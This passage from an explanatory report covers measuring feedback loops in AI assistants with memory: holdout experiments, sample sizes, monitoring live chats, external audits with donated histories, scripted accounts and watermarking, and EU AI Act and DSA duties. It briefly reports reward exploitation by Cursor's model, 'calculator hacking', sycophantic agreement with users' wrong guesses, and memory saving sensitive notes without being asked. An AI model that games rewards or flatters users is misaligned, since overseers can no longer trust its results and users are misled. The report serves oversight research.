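After three months, the company can combine the holdout with a replay by running recent queries from both groups with an empty memory. If the queries from the group with memory now succeed less often, memory has changed what those customers ask or which of them still use the assistant. Changes in who remains are the usual weakness of a long holdout, so the company should report how many people left each group and count everyone it originally assigned when it compares outcomes such as later calls to the helpline.

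Small effects need large groups. Suppose the assistant agrees with a customer's wrong guess in 10% of chats, and the company wants to detect a rise to 12%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (80% power), the number of independent observations per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.12. This gives about 3,840.

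Conversations by the same user are not independent, because some users guess wrongly much more often than others. If each user has m conversations and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the company must multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 11,100 conversations from roughly 560 users. Even with unlimited conversations per user, each group would need at least 384 users.

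With only 3,840 conversations from 192 users per group, a company that corrected its significance test for this correlation would have about a 38% chance of detecting the rise. If memory had no effect, the ordinary test would give a false positive about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

Studying rare behaviour requires far larger samples. Detecting a doubling of calculator hacking from its rate of 35 per 100,000 would take about 67,000 independent observations per group.

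Spillover occurs when a treatment reaches people who were not assigned to it. At the router company, staff might turn chats from the group with memory into help articles that the assistant then retrieves for everyone. Suppose memory raises the rate of agreeing with wrong guesses from 10% to 12%, but the articles raise the holdout group's rate to 11%. The measured difference would then be 1 point instead of 2. Detecting it would take about 16,000 independent observations per group, and even a precise estimate would be half the true effect.

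The company could give each group its own document store, or randomise whole regions so that most copying stays within a group. Randomising by region leaves far fewer independent units. With 1,000 chats per region and a correlation of 0.01 between chats in the same region, each group would need about 42 regions. Answers would still pass between groups through public web pages, and through retraining if the developer trained the next model on both groups' logs and gave it to everyone.

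### Measuring live traffic without reading everyone's chats

All these tests depend on real conversations, which often contain private information. To protect privacy, researchers usually remove identifying details, have a model label the conversations, and see only the totals. The OpenAI study of replays used this approach on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In a separate OpenAI project, models review millions of conversations for signs that something went wrong. They detected complaints, subtle changes in a user's tone, and some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed.

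Privacy rules determine whose conversations are counted. Williams and colleagues included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside developers, and conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process. If more people with sensitive problems opt out, the measured rate of harmful answers could fall without any change in the assistant. A company can at least track how many conversations it excludes and why.

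Privacy also makes it harder to follow up an unusual result. Anthropic said that its privacy practices made users' reports difficult to investigate during the 2025 server faults. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, where participants named possible privacy and security infringements as a barrier. NIST's list of unsolved problems includes detecting drift, keeping logs across distributed systems and capturing feedback loops between people and AI.

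The labelling model is another source of error. If the company replaces it in May, a new trend may only reflect stricter labelling. OpenAI's researchers fixed their labelling procedure before each release and used the same one afterwards. A company that has to change the model can run both versions on the same sample of old conversations to measure the difference.

Tests built from live conversations work best when behaviour is changing. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the OpenAI replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. Where they could be compared with tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before, the replays were right 92% of the time and the other tests 54%. Overall, however, assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as the previous model was about as accurate as using the replays, because many rates hardly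 changed.

Replays and live totals are both unlikely to reveal very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Researchers can oversample conversations where they expect failures, then weight the results to correct for this, much as search engines correct clicks for position. But this works only if they know which conversations are likely to fail, and a new feature may cause failures that no old conversation would trigger.

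## Audits from outside and what the law requires

Nobody outside the router company can rerun the questions from March with the documents from that month, so researchers, regulators and customers have to work from the answers people received, from test accounts, or from text planted where the company might collect it.

### Histories that users donate

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and pass it on to researchers. According to Karnam and colleagues, the copy from ChatGPT contains the user's conversations, with the time of each message and the model used, as well as ratings, shared chats and files. Researchers can therefore follow one person's questions from one model to the next. But the listed contents don't include the system prompt or the memories the model received with each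 question, so researchers often can't tell from a donated history why an answer changed.

The donors are also unusual. Karnam and colleagues recruited them through a website for paid studies, offered up to $12, and required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. About 63% were under 35. People who gave up on ChatGPT after a week couldn't take part, so these histories can't measure a composition effect.

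Users' chat histories do record when ChatGPT saved something. It used to write a note by sending a message to an internal tool called "bio", and Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, searched for these messages in the histories of 80 donors. They found 2,050 notes. Only 84 (4%) followed a request containing words such as "remember" or "save", so the older system saved most notes without being asked. The true share of requested notes may be higher, because the trigger words listed in the paper are English and 60% of these donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

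OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details, such as health or religion, unless the user asked. GPT-4o labelled 7% of the notes as belonging to the GDPR's special categories, which cover such details. Even if these included all 84 notes that users had asked for, about 60 others would have broken the policy. However, GPT-4o's labels matched human labels only 74% of the time.

This method may soon stop working, because a background process now maintains ChatGPT's memory and may leave no such messages in the chats. Other companies' exports may not contain them either. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found that nearly all the major services it examined handled requests satisfactorily, but the amount of data they supplied varied greatly.

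### Accounts with invented histories

Researchers can control an account's history by writing it themselves. In a small trial, *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025) set up three accounts on ChatGPT and three on Replika, a companion chatbot, and gave each an invented name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number. A day later, the researchers claimed that the account's owner had died and asked for details such as the card number.

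The researchers need comparison accounts to learn whether a history changes other answers. For the router assistant, they could use one group of accounts to say that a red light means the line is down, use a second for an equally long chat about something else, and leave a third with no history. They would then ask the same question from all three groups on the same day. Differences between the first two groups' answers would measure the effect of the stated belief, while differences between the last two would measure the effect of having any history.

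Fresh accounts also help separate a growing history from a change in the product. Suppose that over three months the rate of agreement with the belief rises from 20% to 32% in accounts that keep chatting, and from 20% to 25% in accounts opened on each test day. The part due to the history is

(32 − 20) − (25 − 20) = 7 points,

provided that any change to the product affects both groups equally. A new memory system would break this assumption.

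Large tests are difficult to run. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) planned 1,120 accounts, 80 for each of 14 invented people. Only 826 passed verification, and they supplied an average of about 12 days of data each. In the earlier holdout example, detecting a rise from 10% to 12% took about 3,840 independent observations per group. Splitting the 826 accounts into two groups of 413 and asking each account one test question would give far too few observations to detect that rise.

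Results can also be hard to repeat. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reused the methods of two earlier audits, but the audit did not work until the researchers changed the procedure. Researchers often conceal that their test accounts are fake, because a platform might treat known test accounts differently. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the legal risk of this concealment.

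Scripted accounts are well suited to testing memory, but they can't measure how customers adapt, because the script determines what each account asks next.

### Planting text to trace training data

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text's word choices, generated with a secret key. A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the pattern, an effect researchers call radioactivity. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detecting this effect with a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked.

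Detecting a faint pattern takes a lot of output. Suppose the key favours half of the possible words at each point, and training raises a model's use of favoured words from 50% to 51%. Reaching that p-value then takes about

n = (4.26 × 0.5 / 0.01)² ≈ 45,000

independent words. A tester could collect these through an ordinary chat window. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which a dataset's owner publishes only a watermarked rewrite and later checks a suspect model's answers for the pattern.

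Owners can also watermark existing text by having a model rephrase it. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, found that this works well for books but poorly for code, probably because code allows less freedom in wording.

Other tests compare the probabilities that a model assigns to different versions of a text. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner makes several watermarked versions of each document, publishes one and keeps the rest private. If dᵢ is the amount by which the model's perplexity on the private versions of document i exceeds its perplexity on the published one, the test statistic for n documents is

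t = d̄ · √n / s,

where d̄ is the average difference and s is its standard deviation. A model that has seen none of the versions should have no consistent preference for the published ones. The researchers tested this on a small model with one billion parameters.

*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that detects text making up less than 0.001% of the training data, though 0.001% of a trillion words is still ten million words. Both methods also need the model's probabilities for a given text, which a chat window doesn't display.

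A planted fact is easier to check. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) put passages about invented entities into training data and found that models retained this information after further training and fine-tuning. A blogger could describe a router that doesn't exist and later ask a chatbot about it. Web search would have to be off, or the chatbot might retrieve the blog. The method also adds false information to the web.

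Someone could test whether private chats reach training by planting one invented fact in accounts that allow training and another in accounts that don't, without publishing either. If the next model could reproduce only the first, the chats would be the likely source. If it could reproduce neither, that would be only weak evidence that the chats weren't used, because the company might have filtered out the planted text and a few accounts supply very little text anyway. In a fine-tuning set of a million chats of equal length, even 5% of the text would be 50,000 chats.

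### The AI Act and systems that "continue to learn"

The EU's AI Act is unusual in explicitly mentioning feedback loops. Article 15(4), as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must minimise the risk that possibly biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs, and address any feedback loops that remain.

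High-risk uses include filtering job applications and scoring credit, so the router assistant is probably exempt. The wording also covers only biased outputs. In Li's email example, good drafts led users to ask for harder ones, which created a loop but no obvious bias.

There is a good case that a recruiting assistant with fixed weights continues to learn if it saves notes about which candidates recruiters liked. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory passages that accompany the articles, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", without mentioning weights. Article 15(4) refers to outputs that influence later input, which fits a saved note at least as well as a training example. The Act also regulates whole systems, not just models. If only changes in weights counted, a developer could avoid the duty by storing the same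 lessons as text.

The argument against counting new notes and retrieved documents as learning rests on the EU AI Act's definitions. Training data is data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", while input data is data the system receives and uses to produce an output. Notes and retrieved documents fit the second definition. Recital 128 also refers to changes in "the algorithm and the performance", and a new note arguably leaves the algorithm unchanged. If every new input counted as learning, any system with a customer database would "continue to learn", and the phrase would exclude almost no systems.

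The word "automatically" is a reasonable dividing line. An assistant that turns its own results into rules and applies them next time adapts how it works, wherever it stores the rules. A document store that staff edit by hand does not adapt automatically, though one that publishes the assistant's answers without review might. A note that a candidate can start in May only records a fact. This is an interpretation, not settled law. In June, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on related questions, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

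A developer that won this argument would still have to meet another part of Article 15(4), which requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. That requirement could cover a misleading note whether or not saving it counts as learning.

It is harder to decide when a system has changed enough to need a new assessment. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system's risk scores feed several others. The first system's developer makes an update it had declared in advance, and another system starts performing worse although nobody has changed it. It's possible that no single system has undergone a substantial modification. A recruiting assistant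 whose documents slowly change could also get worse without one.

### Monitoring, and when the rules apply

Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, including data on its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Recital 155, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this monitoring as key to handling the risks of systems that continue to learn. The duty also covers high-risk systems with fixed weights.

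The 2026 amendments postponed most of the relevant rules.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Monitoring under Article 72 | 2 August 2026, but without practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |
| Feedback loops and logs, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Feedback loops and logs, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

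The European Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) gives systems already on the market a grace period that lasts as long as their design remains unchanged. A company could therefore release a recruiting assistant in November 2027 and let its memory grow for years. Unless the accumulated notes count as a significant change in design, the assistant might never have to meet the rule on feedback loops.

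Once the high-risk rules apply, developers must keep logs for at least six months, and authorities can request them. Authorities can also obtain the data used to develop a system and, if other checks are insufficient, its source code. Six months of logs may not be enough to investigate a feedback loop that takes a year to form.

The rules for general-purpose models apply to the models behind most chatbots, whatever people use them for. Developers must publish a summary of the content used for training, but users can't learn from it whether a particular chat was included. The duty to address feedback loops applies only to high-risk systems.

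### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives outsiders more access to data, but only for services that the Commission has designated as very large. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that this was the first such decision about an AI chatbot. An official quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

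From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks and pay for independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that approved researchers will also be able to request internal data to study risks to society as a whole. Other researchers will have a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which probably excludes private chats and memories.

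This access would probably help most with studying the retrieval channel. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI how many of the pages ChatGPT cites contain ChatGPT's own earlier answers, which requires comparing the pages with the company's logs.

Whether the duties cover ordinary chat and memory is less certain. ChatGPT had 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If an AI system is part of a designated search engine, the DSA's assessments and audits come first, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

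### What companies disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies explaining which consumer chats they may train on, but not how much those chats contribute to a given model or which user reactions count as success. Cursor has disclosed more about what it counts as success, describing its rewards and two ways its model exploited them. Outsiders can't check any of these accounts without planting text or seeing training records.

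Disclosure about memory is easier to test. Anthropic says Claude's users can open every topic file, whereas OpenAI says the summary it displays may leave out details that ChatGPT can use. Auditors could use scripted accounts to find such omissions, for instance by planting a detail and checking whether an answer depends on it even though the summary doesn't mention it.

Developers gave the most detailed explanations of changes in behaviour after something had gone wrong. OpenAI explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update after withdrawing it, and Anthropic traced the faults in Claude Code after users complained. Developers might never explain a gradual change in such detail if nobody complains about it.

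### What an auditor would still need

A regulator might suspect that memory has led the recruiting assistant to favour graduates of one university. The logs may show that its recommendations shifted, but a change in the recruiters' own preferences could also explain the shift. To tell whether memory was responsible, the regulator would need dated copies of the notes and documents, and a working copy of the system that could answer old requests with an empty memory. For the slower channels, it would also need a record of which later documents and training examples came from the assistant's own answers.

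Even these records wouldn't show what recruiters would have asked for if the assistant had never remembered their choices. Finding that out requires a randomly chosen group of recruiters who used it without memory over the same period. The provisions described here let authorities inspect existing records, but they don't require a company to set up such a group, and nobody can create one afterwards.
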